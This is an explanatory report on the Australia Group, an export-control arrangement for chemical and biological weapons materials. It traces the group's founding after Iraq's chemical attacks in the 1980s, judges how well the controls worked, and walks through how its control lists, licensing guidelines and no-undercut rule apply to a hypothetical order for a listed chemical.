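# The Australia Group: export controls alongside the chemical and biological weapons treaties

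## Background: the treaties, the materials and the export licence

The Australia Group is an informal arrangement through which 42 states and the European Union coordinate their controls on exports that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The Australia Group's *History* traces it to a meeting of 15 states and the European Commission in Brussels in June 1985. The Group is named after Australia because Australia proposed that meeting. Australia is also the permanent chair, and its foreign ministry provides the small secretariat. The Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance* (2021) notes that the Group has no charter or constitution. No treaty obliges participants, as members are usually called, to carry out its decisions. Participants hold a plenary once a year, usually in Paris, and take all decisions by consensus. Most are European, but they also include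 Argentina, India, Japan, Mexico, South Korea and the United States. Russia and China are not participants, though both control some of the same items.

The Group started while governments in Geneva were still negotiating a treaty to ban chemical weapons, and it had been operating for almost twelve years when that treaty entered into force. Its record is therefore relevant to whether a quick arrangement among suppliers can serve part of a treaty's purpose before the treaty exists, and with what drawbacks. The same question now arises for AI, because the United States has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips since 2022, while no treaty limits the most capable AI systems.

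The Australia Group's *Objectives of the Group* says that export licensing is "not a substitute" for strict and universal observance of the treaties. The group's *Background Paper*, written around 2000, concedes that nobody can establish the effect of the controls "in an absolute manner", but claims that they cut off some sources of supply and made chemical weapons more expensive to acquire. That claim comes from the people who run the controls, so it needs checking against what particular buyers managed to get.

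### What the law forbade in early 1984

In early 1984, a United Nations team found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. Neither of the two general treaties on chemical and biological weapons at the time prohibited states from owning chemical weapons.

The Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925 bans the use in war of poisonous gases and of "bacteriological methods of warfare", but not their development, production or storage. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, reads it as a contract in which the parties agreed to be bound only "as between themselves", so a state attacked with gas could answer with gas, and no party was bound towards an enemy that had not joined. A stockpile kept for retaliation was therefore lawful. Several governments stated these limits in reservations when they ratified, and most of them have since withdrawn the reservations. The Protocol also set up no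 body to investigate violations, as The Trench's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) notes.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) went much further, but only for biological weapons. States could sign it from 10 April 1972, and it took effect almost three years later, on 26 March 1975. The parties undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or transfer such weapons, and to destroy any they have, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Negotiators finished the treaty relatively quickly but included no means of verification, a fact sheet from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons notes (OPCW, 2020). They also required the parties to keep negotiating about chemical weapons.

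Walker (2022), who worked on arms control at the British Foreign Office for 35 years, counts some twenty years of talks after 1972 in *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making*. One likely reason they took so long is that many governments wanted the weapons. UNODA repeats an estimate that about 25 states were developing a chemical capability in the 1970s and 1980s. The Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating forum in Geneva, had a working group on chemical weapons. *Genesis and Historical Development*, a history from India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), recounts that the group's first task was only to define the issues to be negotiated. It did not get the job of working out a ban's contents until 1984. The United States tabled a full draft in the same year, and the talks sped up. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature in January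 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. It bans possession as well as use, and 193 states are now parties.

In early 1984, a government could lawfully make and store nerve gas. The BWC barred its parties from helping anyone acquire biological weapons, but no general treaty required chemical companies, or the states where they did business, to refuse orders for the ingredients of chemical weapons. Only the exporter's own national law could stop such a sale.

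### Why the materials are hard to control

A state that wants chemical weapons but lacks the industry to make everything itself buys precursors, the chemicals used to make the agents. Most precursors also have ordinary commercial uses. The Christian Science Monitor's *Introducing THIODIGLYCOL a versatile product with a good balance of properties* (1988) took its headline from an advertisement in a chemical trade magazine. Textile printers and makers of photographic developer and ballpoint pen ink use thiodiglycol, which is also a precursor of mustard gas, the blistering agent used in the First World War. An order from a weapons plant can therefore look identical on paper to one from an ink factory.

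Export officials use the term "dual-use item" for goods, software or technology with both civilian and weapons uses. The term covers equipment as well as chemicals. The Arms Control Association's examples include chemical equipment such as reactors, storage tanks, pumps and valves, and biological equipment such as fermenters and freeze-dryers. No list can cover everything that matters. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* observes that chlorine is used in industry all over the world and is not in the CWC's schedules, the treaty's lists of chemicals, yet attackers have recently used it as a weapon.

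Diplomats met this difficulty as early as 1925, and their first idea was an export control. At the League of Nations conference on the arms trade that produced the Geneva Protocol, the American delegate Theodore Burton proposed that states prohibit the export of poison gases intended for war. He saw two problems with his proposal. Somebody would have to distinguish gases for war from gases for industry, and countries that made gas could go on arming themselves while those that made none would have to do without.

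A technical committee consulted chemists, physiologists and bacteriologists, and gave up trying to separate the materials of chemical warfare from those of ordinary industry. According to The Trench, its rapporteur, the Italian general De Marinis, told the conference that "all the materials required for chemical warfare are in everyday use in peace industries". A French colonel thought that states might at best forbid the sale of certain filled shells, but never of the substances themselves. Greece, Turkey and Brazil pressed the point about inequality. The British delegate objected that a ban on exporting gas would not prevent anyone from using it. The conference dropped the export ban and outlawed use instead.

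Sixty years later the Australia Group adopted export controls, which this conference had rejected. By then it was unlawful to use the weapons, and states could base a refusal to supply on that. Participants also chose licences over a ban, so that they could still allow exports for everyday uses. The inequality remained, because in 1985 and for years afterwards a supplier state could lawfully hold the weapons whose ingredients it was refusing to others.

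### What an export licence does

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular export. The seller applies for it to its own government. Suppose a firm in a participating state has an order for thiodiglycol from an ink maker abroad. The chemical is on the control list, the agreed list of items whose export requires a licence, so the firm must apply before it ships. Officials grant or refuse the licence after considering who the buyer is, what the goods are for and whether they might end up somewhere else. The Group does not vote on the case and cannot overrule the decision. The Australia Group (2026) said after its June plenary that all participants keep "sovereign control" over licensing and judge the risks for themselves. They share the control list, which now includes 89 precursors according to the Australia Group's *Activities*.

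Licensing lets a government see trade it would otherwise know little about and gives it legal authority to stop a sale. Unlike a ban, it requires each case to be reviewed before a decision is made. The *Background Paper* states that the measures are "not automatic bans" and that governments should refuse a licence only where they have a particular concern about diversion to weapons.

A licensing rule covers an item and in principle applies to any buyer, whereas a government imposes a sanction on a particular country, company or person, usually over something they have done. The sanction may cut off goods that have nothing to do with weapons.

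The Australia Group maintains that its licensing has a minimal impact on total trade and affects sales to only a small number of countries, but it offers no trade figures in support. Even if the claim is right, for those few countries a long run of refusals works in practice much like an embargo.

### A treaty and a plurilateral arrangement compared

In diplomacy, a plurilateral agreement is one among a limited set of states, unlike a treaty open to all. The CWC and the Australia Group deal with many of the same chemicals but are set up very differently.

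| | Treaty: the CWC | Plurilateral arrangement: the Australia Group |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Any state | A state that meets the criteria and has the consent of every participant |
| What binds members | International law | A political commitment, which each participant puts into its own national law |
| Who verifies | The OPCW, through declarations and on-site inspections | Nobody; participants exchange information and report refusals to one another |
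| How rules change | Through the procedures laid down in the treaty, which involve all its parties | By consensus among participants, at a meeting or between meetings |
| What happens to outsiders | They may join when they choose; until then the treaty restricts some trade in listed chemicals with them | They have no vote and no access to the confidential exchanges; sales to them of listed items need a licence |

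Joining the Group is harder than the table makes it look. According to *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025), an applicant must make, export or tranship controlled items, be a party in good standing to both the BWC and the CWC, and already have a working system of licences and penalties. Existing participants also consider whether they would trust the applicant with intelligence. Only Mexico (2013) and India (2018) have joined since 2007, although many more states have built export control systems in that time.

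Such a group is quick to set up in large part because it creates no legal obligations, so nobody has to ratify anything. But cooperation then depends, according to the Australia Group's *Introduction*, "solely on a shared commitment" to the Group's goals and on the strength of each participant's own measures. If a participant grows lax, the others have no legal remedy. Such a group can still be slow to act once it exists. Critics whom Brockmann cites complain that the Australia Group meets at most twice a year and needs consensus to act, though he also finds that it has agreed on changes to its lists more consistently than the other export control regimes, which deal with nuclear, missile and conventional arms technology.

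Treaties and export licensing differ most in verification. OPCW inspectors routinely visit declared military and industrial sites to check what a state has reported (World Federation of United Nations Associations, *OPCW Study Guide*, 2025). Licensing officers in a supplier state have only the application and whatever their intelligence services can add, with no right to inspect the buyer's plant. However, not every treaty provides for inspections, and the BWC has been in force for half a century without a verification body.

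States outside the group object most to the last row of the table. The Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of mostly developing states, argues that its members already gave up these weapons by joining the two conventions. It says that suppliers who still restrict trade with them are breaking the BWC's promise of technical exchange for peaceful purposes. Other non-participants add that a rejected licence application amounts to an accusation of seeking chemical or biological weapons. The participants reply that their controls have the same aims as the treaties and help to implement them.

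That reply does not deal with the complaint about having no say. Many states outside the Group apply its published lists in their own law, and Brockmann describes the lists as de facto international standards. A state can also become an "adherent" by formally declaring that it will follow the lists and guidelines. Kazakhstan did so in 2015, and Albania and Montenegro followed in 2025. Adherents get briefings and help in applying the rules, but they have no vote on what goes on the lists.

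## Iraq and the founding of the Group, 1983 to 1991

### From Iran's complaint to the first controls

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, and by November Tehran Radio was accusing Iraqi forces of chemical bombing. The outside world did not take such charges seriously for more than three years, according to *Chemical Warfare in the Iraq-Iran War* (1984), a fact sheet from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). On 3 November 1983 Iran told the United Nations for the first time that Iraq was using chemical weapons, and it repeated an earlier request for a mission to inspect damage to civilian targets.

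Iraq replied that the UN should carry out the whole of the resolution on the war that the Security Council had just passed. Letters went back and forth for months. In February 1984 Iran's foreign minister told the Conference on Disarmament that Iraq had made at least 49 chemical attacks, which had killed 109 people. On 5 March the US State Department announced that it too believed Iraq had used lethal chemical weapons. Two days later the Red Cross reported that the injuries of 160 men in Tehran hospitals pointed to the use of substances that international law prohibits.

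The Secretary-General then sent four specialists to Iran: a Swedish chemist, a Spanish army doctor, a Swiss colonel who worked on chemical defence, and Peter Dunn, an Australian defence scientist. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Specialists Appointed by the Secretary-General to Investigate Allegations* (1984), they left on 13 March, spent six days in the country and handed in their findings on 21 March. They took liquid from an unexploded bomb in the war zone, and laboratories in Sweden and Switzerland identified it as mustard gas. A second sample, which the Iranians supplied, contained the nerve agent tabun. The Secretary-General passed the report, numbered S/16433, to the Security Council on 26 March.

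Later accounts credit this report with more than it contained. The Secretary-General had asked the specialists whether anyone had used chemical weapons in Iran and, if so, what type and to what extent. They answered yes, but SIPRI pointed out that neither they nor the Security Council named the guilty party. A UN mission did so two years later. The Australia Group credits the 1984 team with finding that Iraq had obtained some of its materials through legitimate trade. But SIPRI studied the report within weeks and found only negative evidence in it about where the mustard gas came from. In May 1984, SIPRI was still unsure whether Iraq had made the weapons or imported them.

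American officials told the press that Iraq had recently placed an unexpected volume of orders for certain chemicals, and that Japan, West Germany and other European countries had been exporting them. Journalists soon reported that private West German firms had built facilities in Iraq to make the nerve agent sarin. The legal scholar Timothy McCormack recounts these reports in his 1993 paper *Some Australian Efforts to Promote Chemical Weapons Non-Proliferation and Disarmament*.

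Governments acted on such reports without waiting for proof. On 30 March, four days after the Secretary-General released the specialists' findings, the United States began to require licences for exports of five chemicals to Iraq and Iran, and urged other governments to do the same. Britain followed on 12 April with the same five and three more. Other European governments announced embargoes of varying scope, and on 15 May the foreign ministers of the European Community agreed in principle on a common policy. On 2 August, Australia added eight chemicals to its customs regulations, so that exporters needed a licence from the Minister for Defence. Dunn's part in the mission may have helped, since McCormack thought it made the findings more widely known in Australia.

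### Why separate lists failed

The controls of 1984 left gaps because each government had written its own. That April, an exporter needed a licence to send 2-chloroethanol to Iraq from Britain but not from the United States. The American rule also covered only exports to Iran and Iraq, whereas the Australian regulation applied to a chemical wherever it was going. A buyer refused in one country could order from a firm in another. The first government would then have lost its exporter a sale without keeping the chemical from the buyer, which gave other governments a reason to delay their own controls.

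SIPRI listed several chemicals closely related to the controlled ones that were "conspicuously absent" from even the longest of these lists. Adding a chemical meant more paperwork for ordinary trade, and a government had little reason to impose that on its own industry if foreign competitors escaped it.

Officials in the European Community had started consulting each other on which chemicals to restrict. McCormack reports rumours that some importing states were considering how to get around the restrictions. In April 1985 Australia proposed a meeting of the countries with export licensing. National controls had then been in place for about a year without ending the attacks. On 8 April, according to *Medical expert reports use of chemical weapons in Iran-Iraq war*, a doctor from the 1984 mission who had examined Iranian soldiers in European hospitals reported that mustard gas had injured them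 in March.

Fifteen states and the European Commission met at the Australian embassy in Brussels in June 1985. They agreed that it was worth exploring how to make their existing export controls more effective and that they should meet again, but they established little formally.

Once the lists were harmonised and fifteen governments required a licence for the same chemical, a buyer could not avoid the requirement by moving an order from one of them to another. Exporters also had less reason to complain that those in other participating countries were free to sell. McCormack cites Julian Perry Robinson, a specialist in chemical and biological warfare at the University of Sussex, who found that participants used the meetings to share both information on how each of them ran its controls and intelligence on which states were trying to acquire the weapons. By comparing orders that look harmless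 individually, several governments may see that one buyer is collecting the ingredients of a weapon.

A common list could not restrict suppliers in countries that did not take part in the Brussels talks. The early list was also short. In March 1987, nearly two years after the first meeting, Australia's government told its parliament that its regulations covered eight chemicals and that it had recently decided to add another 22. The early list also left out chemical plant equipment, which the participants addressed only later in the decade.

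### The speed of the Group and of the treaty

The United States presented its draft of the Chemical Weapons Convention in the same year as the specialists' report, so the Group and the draft treaty date from almost the same time.

| Event | Date | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| *The Group* | | *since the UN report* |
| Secretary-General releases the UN report | 26 March 1984 | – |
| First American controls | 30 March 1984 | 4 days |
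| Australia's list of eight chemicals | 2 August 1984 | just over 4 months |
| Australia proposes a meeting | April 1985 | about a year |
| First meeting in Brussels | June 1985 | about 15 months |
| *The treaty* | | *since the US draft* |
| United States tables its draft | 1984 | – |
| CWC opens for signature | 13 January 1993 | nearly 9 years |
| CWC enters into force | 29 April 1997 | about 13 years |

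The comparison overstates the Group's early achievements. In June 1985 its participants had only promised to keep talking, while the treaty of 1997 legally bound its parties to destroy their stocks and admit inspectors. The controls that stopped shipments in 1984 were national ones that governments had imposed without any group. A fairer date for the Group's first practical result would be when its participants had put a substantially longer common list into their own law, which Australia did in 1987 at the earliest. Even by that measure, the Group was working about ten years before the treaty.

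Part of the difference is procedural. Moss (2001) explains in *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* that the treaty could enter into force only 180 days after the 65th state had ratified it. It also had to wait at least two years from the day it opened for signature, so the earliest possible date was January 1995, and in 1993 McCormack still expected it to take effect then. Hungary, the 65th state, did not ratify until late 1996, so bringing the finished text into force took more than four years. The Group's participants had nothing to ratify, and they mostly did not need new statutes because a minister could add a list to their existing export laws. Australia, for example, amended customs regulations that dated from 1958.

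Verification took up far more of the negotiators' time than ratification did. Moss finds that it was an overriding concern for most delegations throughout the talks, and that distrust between the Cold War blocs constantly hindered progress. A state that gives up a weapon wants to know that its rivals have given it up too. The governments meeting in Brussels were not giving up weapons. The United States and France, which both took part in the Group, held stocks of nerve agents, by SIPRI's account, and they kept them. Each participant had to watch only its own exporters, which it could do without inspecting anyone else. The Group also didn't need the Soviet Union's agreement, but without the Soviet bloc it had no influence over what Soviet-bloc suppliers sold.

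A small number of industrial countries exported most of the chemicals in question, so fifteen governments were enough to make a useful start. Drafting a first list of precursors also took only a few specialists, while the treaty negotiators had to write inspection procedures that every chemical industry in the world could accept. The historian David Lee, in an article for the Group's fortieth anniversary, credits the original list to Robert Mathews, an Australian defence scientist who had studied chemical agents and their precursors as part of his job from 1968 to 1978.

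The participants also did not have to agree on a new rule against using chemical weapons, because the Geneva Protocol already prohibited it. Iran had joined the Protocol in 1929 and Iraq in 1931, and the specialists' report had shown that someone was violating it. The Australia Group describes the first controls as meeting a "political requirement for a response" to that violation and to the evidence about Iraq's suppliers. A government whose companies might have sold the ingredients had to act visibly within weeks, and licensing was the measure it could take alone.

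### What Iraq bought

The fullest evidence on Iraq's purchases comes from UNMOVIC, the UN commission that took over weapons inspections there before the 2003 war. Its inspectors and their predecessors worked from contracts, bank records, labels on crates, interviews and information from former suppliers. UNMOVIC's *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005) counts more than 200 foreign suppliers that provided major items for Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes between the mid-1970s and 1990. About 80 branches of foreign banks handled the payments. Only some of the suppliers knew what Iraq wanted the goods for.

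Iraq bought about 95 per cent of its chemical weapons precursors and the vast majority of its processing equipment abroad. Foreign contractors also designed most of its production plants, though not as weapons plants. Until the mid-1980s, Iraqi agencies approached companies directly, signed contracts and left the shipping to the seller. This dependence on imports made Iraq in 1984 a promising case for using export controls to stop a state from making chemical weapons.

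According to UNMOVIC, after the controls came in, Iraq moved most of its purchasing to companies in countries that had not yet introduced licensing or did not fully apply it. It tried to buy far more of some items than it needed, in case shortages got worse. It also deceived suppliers about where their goods were going, and acquired more than 1,000 tons of precursors through such indirect purchases. These methods cost Iraq more than buying openly.

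The countries on either side of this shift are harder to establish. *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, a chapter of UNMOVIC's compendium on Iraq's programmes, explains that UNMOVIC deliberately left out the names of supplier states, companies and individuals. Governments had handed over their most sensitive records only once they trusted the inspectors to keep them secret, and some would not disclose the extent of their help at all. The public UN record therefore does not show how much any one country sold to Iraq before and after 1985.

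Most of what is known about particular countries comes from other sources. For the early period, these are the American statements about Japan and West Germany and the press reports about West German plant builders. For later in the war, the evidence concerns Egypt. After the invasion of 2003, the CIA's Iraq Survey Group, which investigated what had become of Iraq's weapons programmes, reported that Egypt had secretly supplied technology and specialists in the 1980s and had helped Iraq make "technological leaps" in poison gas. *Egypt helped Iraq create chemical weapons*, an Associated Press story in the Lawrence Journal-World, also reports Egypt's denial. If the finding is right, Iraq received substantial help that a list of controlled chemicals could not have stopped. An Australian or German licensing officer would have had no say over an Egyptian chemist who travelled to Baghdad.

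According to McCormack's summary, Perry Robinson found in a 1992 paper that the Group's existence had prompted new sources of supply in Asia and Latin America for at least some of the listed chemicals. This is to be expected when established sellers withdraw and the buyer still has money. McCormack replies that the new sources charged more and could not match the quantities that participants had been able to supply. He gives no prices or tonnages, so his claim is a reasonable guess about a young industry.

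In May 1988, three months before the war ended, the Security Council called on all states, including suppliers outside the Group, to apply or establish strict controls on the export to either belligerent of chemicals used to make chemical weapons (resolution 612). The fifteen states that met in Brussels had come to much the same view three years earlier.

### Iraq's own production

Iraq also responded by setting out to make the precursors itself. In *Iraq's Chemical Warfare Program* (August 1990), the CIA assessed that this effort began after the United States and other Western countries started to control sales, and that construction of three facilities near Habbaniyah, west of Baghdad, began in 1984. The CIA thought Iraq wanted protection from the kind of embargo its buyers had faced during the war.

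Export controls were probably not Iraq's only motive for making its own precursors. UNMOVIC's *Overview of the chemical weapon programme of Iraq* (2006) records that when Iraq first planned a large chemical weapons complex, in 1975, two of the four plants were for precursors. Iraq abandoned that construction in 1978, but the plan shows that it wanted its own supply nine years before anybody refused to sell to it. UNMOVIC also dates several projects for critical precursors to the years after 1988, later than the CIA's account suggests. Both accounts can be right if Iraq began building in the mid-1980s and expanded the effort after the war. On either dating, the controls made an existing ambition more urgent.

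The CIA expected Iraq to be making nearly all the precursors it needed by 1993, and thought it might then be able to produce about 4,000 tons of agent a year, twice its rate at the end of the Iran-Iraq War. The Gulf War of 1991 left this forecast untested. If it was right, the controls would have lost most of their effect on Iraq's chemical programme nine years after they began and four years before the treaty entered into force. Such controls mainly need to work until a treaty arrives, and they might well have failed to do so in the case that led to the Group's founding.

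### Iraq's use of the weapons after 1985

Iraq increased its use of chemical weapons after the Brussels meeting. A UN mission that visited Iran in February and March 1986 concluded unanimously that Iraqi forces had used them "on many occasions", and found that the attacks were continuing on a more intense scale than before, according to *Iraqi use of chemical weapons 'on many occasions' asserted by specialists*. McCormack calls 1988 the worst year. That March, Iraq attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja, where Red Cross representatives estimated that as many as 5,000 civilians died. The attacks ended in August, when the fighting stopped.

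Iraq later declared to the UN how much agent it had loaded into bombs, shells and warheads each year. The figures in UNMOVIC's overview, rounded here, follow the same course:

| Year | Tons of agent loaded into munitions |
|---|---|
| 1983 | 230 |
| 1984 | 310 |
| 1985 | 115 |
| 1986 | 325 |
| 1987 | 1,175 |
| 1988 | 915 |
| 1989 | none declared on a large scale |
| 1990 | 250 |

About four-fifths of the total dates from 1986 or later, after the Group had begun meeting. Iraq filled munitions with nearly four times as much agent in 1987 as in 1984. The controls did not stop Iraq's programme from growing.

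The controls may have caused the drop in 1985, but UNMOVIC places Iraq's supply problems in the late 1980s, and the pace of filling may have depended as much on the fighting and on technical trouble at the plants as on deliveries. The large totals of 1987 and 1988 do not prove that purchases grew as much as output, because Iraq may have produced some of that agent from chemicals it had bought before the controls or in the rush to stockpile afterwards. UN inspectors could not fully verify the figures because Iraq said it had destroyed the records.

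### What the controls achieved

The best evidence that the controls had some effect is Iraq's acknowledgement, reported by UNMOVIC, that measures by individual states, the Group and a parallel arrangement for missile technology had "significantly affected" its weapons programmes in the late 1980s. The chemical programme ran short of precursors and equipment, which UNMOVIC attributes largely to new export controls in the countries where Iraq had preferred to buy.

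Iraq had reason to dwell on its difficulties in this testimony. UNMOVIC based the procurement chapter on a declaration that Iraq submitted in 2002, when it was trying to persuade the world that its weapons programmes had amounted to less than people feared. The CIA took a nearly opposite view of the war years in its 1990 paper, judging that Iraq had "little difficulty" in obtaining the raw materials for the production it achieved. But the CIA was writing before inspectors had been inside the plants and may have missed shortages that Iraqi officials knew about. Both accounts may also be right, if Iraq obtained enough to produce about 2,000 tons a year but wanted to produce more. Either way, the shortages were not crippling. Inspectors supervising the destruction of Iraq's stocks after 1991 found more than 3,000 tons of precursors still there.

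The biological programme provides the clearest case of a failed purchase. Iraq tried to buy fermentation equipment for a dedicated biological weapons plant but was refused. It instead took equipment from sites that had acquired it earlier for legitimate purposes, and used a plant that a foreign contractor had built to make foot-and-mouth disease vaccine. The refusal kept Iraq from equipping the dedicated plant but did not stop it from making biological weapons. It is also uncertain whether the Group was responsible for the refusal, since its participants adopted common controls on biological agents only in the early 1990s and UNMOVIC does not say which government turned the order down.

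The participants have made fairly modest claims about the controls. In 1989 the Australian government said that they had made it "more difficult, more time-consuming and more costly" to obtain key ingredients. McCormack finds that other members shared this position, and that neither Australia nor any other participant claimed the Group could prevent proliferation. The Iraqi evidence supports the claims about difficulty and cost more than the claim about time, because no one has shown that a particular weapon reached Iraqi forces later than it otherwise would have.

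The Australia Group suggests in its background paper that export controls forced some states to use less efficient production methods, and in other cases "may have" made chemical weapons so expensive that governments lost interest. It names no government that did so. A state that quietly gives up on chemical weapons leaves little evidence, so the claim may be impossible to check even if it is true.

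The Group is more confident about its effect on its own members. It says it has made participating governments and their industries aware of the risk of unintentionally helping a weapons programme, and has helped them avoid it. McCormack also treats this as a separate purpose, and suspects that fear of embarrassment was a significant motive for taking part. West Germany had reason for such fear later in the decade, when its firms were found to be involved in Libya's chemical weapons programme. Keeping its own companies out of the trade benefits a government even if the buyer finds another seller, but it does little for the people attacked with the weapons.

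It is unclear how much the controls mattered, because there is no public count of the licences that participants refused to Iraq, no series of the prices Iraq paid before and after 1985, and no estimate of what Iraq would have produced if Western suppliers had stayed in the market. Without that estimate, the rise in Iraqi output does not show whether the controls did almost nothing or held back a still larger programme.

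The Gulf War of 1991 interrupted Iraq's precursor projects, and the Security Council then required Iraq to give up its chemical weapons under international supervision. UNMOVIC reports that between 1991 and 1994 UN inspectors oversaw the destruction of 22,000 filled munitions, 690 tons of agent, the remaining precursors and more than 100 major pieces of production equipment. The inspectors could do this because Iraq had lost the war and the Council had given them the right to enter the plants.

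## How the control lists and rules work: one export followed through

In 1984, Iraq's buyers faced a few short national lists that did not match. Buyers today face five shared lists, plus rules on what a government should do when one of its firms gets an order for a listed item. A hypothetical order for a single chemical shows how the lists and rules work together, and how much they leave each government to decide.

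### The five lists

The Australia Group's five control lists cover chemical weapons precursors, chemical manufacturing equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. The two equipment lists also cover related technology and software.

The 1 October 2025 version of the Australia Group's *Export Control List* (2025) has 91 numbered precursors. The total of 89 on the Group's *Activities* page probably predates the last two additions. The list shows where each of the first 65 chemicals falls in the CWC's schedules, and it marks 25 of them "Not Listed", including sodium cyanide and potassium fluoride. An exporter in a participating state therefore needs a licence for some chemicals that the treaty's schedules do not name.

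The Group added chemical equipment to its controls after Western suppliers helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. It last revised the equipment list, the *Control List of Dual-Use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment* (2026), on 12 March 2026. The list opens with a note meant to stop sellers from avoiding the controls by fitting a listed pump into an unlisted machine. The controls still apply if the pump is the main thing the buyer is getting and can feasibly be removed.

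The Australia Group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026) now covers 57 viruses, 22 bacteria, 22 toxins and two fungi. It also covers genetic material, such as a gene specific to a listed virus, even when the virus itself is absent. Vaccines are exempt, as are botulinum toxin products that a state has authorised as medicines.

The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) has 11 entries for equipment, from complete high-containment laboratories to machines that make peptides. Most entries have a threshold. A fermenter, for instance, needs a licence if it holds 20 litres or more. "Technology" means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, including training and advice given by telephone. Participants exempt basic scientific research and information in the public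 domain. They control software only where an entry names it.

### How the lists grew

The precursor list began in 1985 as a small common core. By 1989 participants also had a warning list of 50 chemicals, and by the early 1990s they controlled 54. The Federation of American Scientists' *Australia Group Export Controls* (1995), in a copy updated in September 1996, starts with the same chemicals in the same order as the current list. It also gives their commercial uses, including insecticides, plastics, fire retardants and lubricant additives. A later profile, NTI's *Australia Group (AG)*, puts the total at "over 60".

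The precursor list has grown slowly and unevenly since the early 1990s. Of the 37 precursors added since the list had 54 entries, a block of 24 relates to the Novichok nerve agents. The two most recent additions are dipropylamine and 1,1,3,3-tetraethylguanidine.

The biological lists came later than the chemical ones. The Group had extended its work to biological weapons by 1990 according to the Arms Control Association, or in 1991 according to Brockmann. In June 2002 the participants added eight toxins, bringing the number listed to 19, and lowered the fermenter threshold from 100 litres to 20, according to a press release reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Australia Group Agrees New CBW Export Control Measures* (2002). They presented the lower threshold as protection against terrorists, who might manage with smaller equipment than a state would want. At the same meeting they agreed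 for the first time to control "intangible" transfers, meaning know-how that leaves the country by email, telephone or fax.

Participants also consolidate the lists and remove items from them. After a meeting in November 2013, they merged the list of animal pathogens into the list of biological agents, according to a US government notice reprinted in Visual Compliance's *Implementation of the Australia Group (AG) November 2013 Intersessional Decisions*. This reduced the number of lists from six to five. In March 2026, they removed one virus.

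### An order for a listed chemical

Suppose a trading company in a state outside the Group asks a manufacturer in Flanders, the northern region of Belgium, for a shipment of thiodiglycol. The trading company says it is buying for a local firm that makes ballpoint pen ink.

The manufacturer first has to classify its product. Thiodiglycol is entry number 1 on the precursor list, and it is controlled under any trade name because the control covers every chemical with the same structural formula. The list also gives each chemical's Chemical Abstracts Service (CAS) number, which helps staff recognise the chemical under an unfamiliar name. According to a technical note, staff should not rely on these numbers alone, because some forms of a chemical, and mixtures that contain it, have different ones.

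If the order were for a blend containing thiodiglycol, the manufacturer would also have to check the rules for mixtures. Governments cannot sensibly license every product with a trace of a listed chemical, but a control covering only the pure substance would be easy to evade. The participants' guidelines refer to a common approach to mixtures but don't give the cut-off, so exporters have to look for it in national law. This order is for the pure chemical, so the manufacturer applies to the Flemish authorities for a licence.

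Officials deciding whether to license the export can consult the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), the current version of guidelines that participants first adopted in June 2002. The Group had no formal licensing guidelines for its first 17 years.

The trading company will not use the chemical itself, so the officials ask for an end-user certificate that names both the importer and the ink maker. They have to judge whether the certificate is authentic and whether the goods are likely to reach the ink maker. The 2002 guidelines listed five factors. The current version lists eight, adding the role of brokers and other middlemen, the quality of export controls in transit countries, and the risk that terrorists will get hold of the goods.

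The remaining factors include whether either company has taken part in secret procurement before, what the recipient state is doing in chemistry, and whether it belongs to the CWC. Officials also consider whether the stated use makes sense and whether another government has already refused this user. The list is "non-exhaustive", so they may consider other things too. They should also make sure that the buyer does not intend to re-export the chemical, or that any re-export will be under similar controls or need their consent.

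Suppose the officials find that the ink maker is too small to use so much thiodiglycol, and that the trading company once bought laboratory equipment for a military institute. Neither fact proves that anyone is making mustard gas, but the guidelines do not require proof. A government should refuse if it judges that the goods are meant for a weapons programme or that there is "a significant risk of diversion", and it must base that judgment on "all available, persuasive information". The Flemish authorities refuse the licence.

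An honest ink maker could easily lose an order this way. Trading companies sell to many customers, and a small firm may buy in bulk to save on freight. The Group's guidelines contain no procedure for the buyer to see the evidence or appeal, though the law of the exporting country may offer a remedy.

### The buyer tries a second country

Belgium now notifies the other participants that it has refused the sale, so their officials don't have to discover the problem for themselves. Participants also discuss procurement in a meeting called the Information Exchange, which Brockmann describes as the main place for assessments of particular countries and trends in illicit buying. Customs officers and prosecutors compare cases in a separate meeting.

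The trading company then sends the same order to a supplier in Canada. Under the no-undercut rule, Canadian officials may not approve an export that is "essentially identical" to the one Belgium refused until they have consulted Belgium. This means an export to the same consignee of the same chemical, or of equipment with the same or similar specifications and performance. The rule no longer applies if the refusal has expired or Belgium has withdrawn it.

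The pledge's wording is narrower than the Arms Control Association's summary, which describes it as covering a particular export to a specific country. A Belgian refusal does not oblige Canada to consult anyone before selling thiodiglycol to a different firm in the same state, although Canadian officials would probably want to know how the two firms were connected.

Consultation does not give Belgium a veto. Canadian officials might hear the Flemish evidence, decide that their own information about the ink maker is better, and grant the licence. They would then have to explain the decision to other governments whose intelligence they will want in future, which would probably be a stronger restraint than the wording of the rule. No public record shows how often such consultations take place or how they end.

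The rule mainly benefits the government that refuses first, which in 1984 had no protection against being undercut. The Flemish manufacturer can now at least expect that its Canadian rival will not get the order unless the two governments consult first, but it has no such assurance about a supplier in China or Russia.

### An order for something not on the list

Suppose the trading company next asks another Flemish firm for a 15-litre fermenter. This is below the 20-litre threshold, so the firm would not ordinarily need a licence. The participants' experts have proposed including fermenters under 20 litres in guidance meant to raise awareness in industry, with special attention to combined orders.

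The authorities can still stop the sale under the catch-all control in two situations. If they have intelligence about the buyer, they can inform the exporter that the fermenter may be intended for a biological weapons programme, and the exporter then needs a licence. If the exporter itself is aware of such a purpose, it must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

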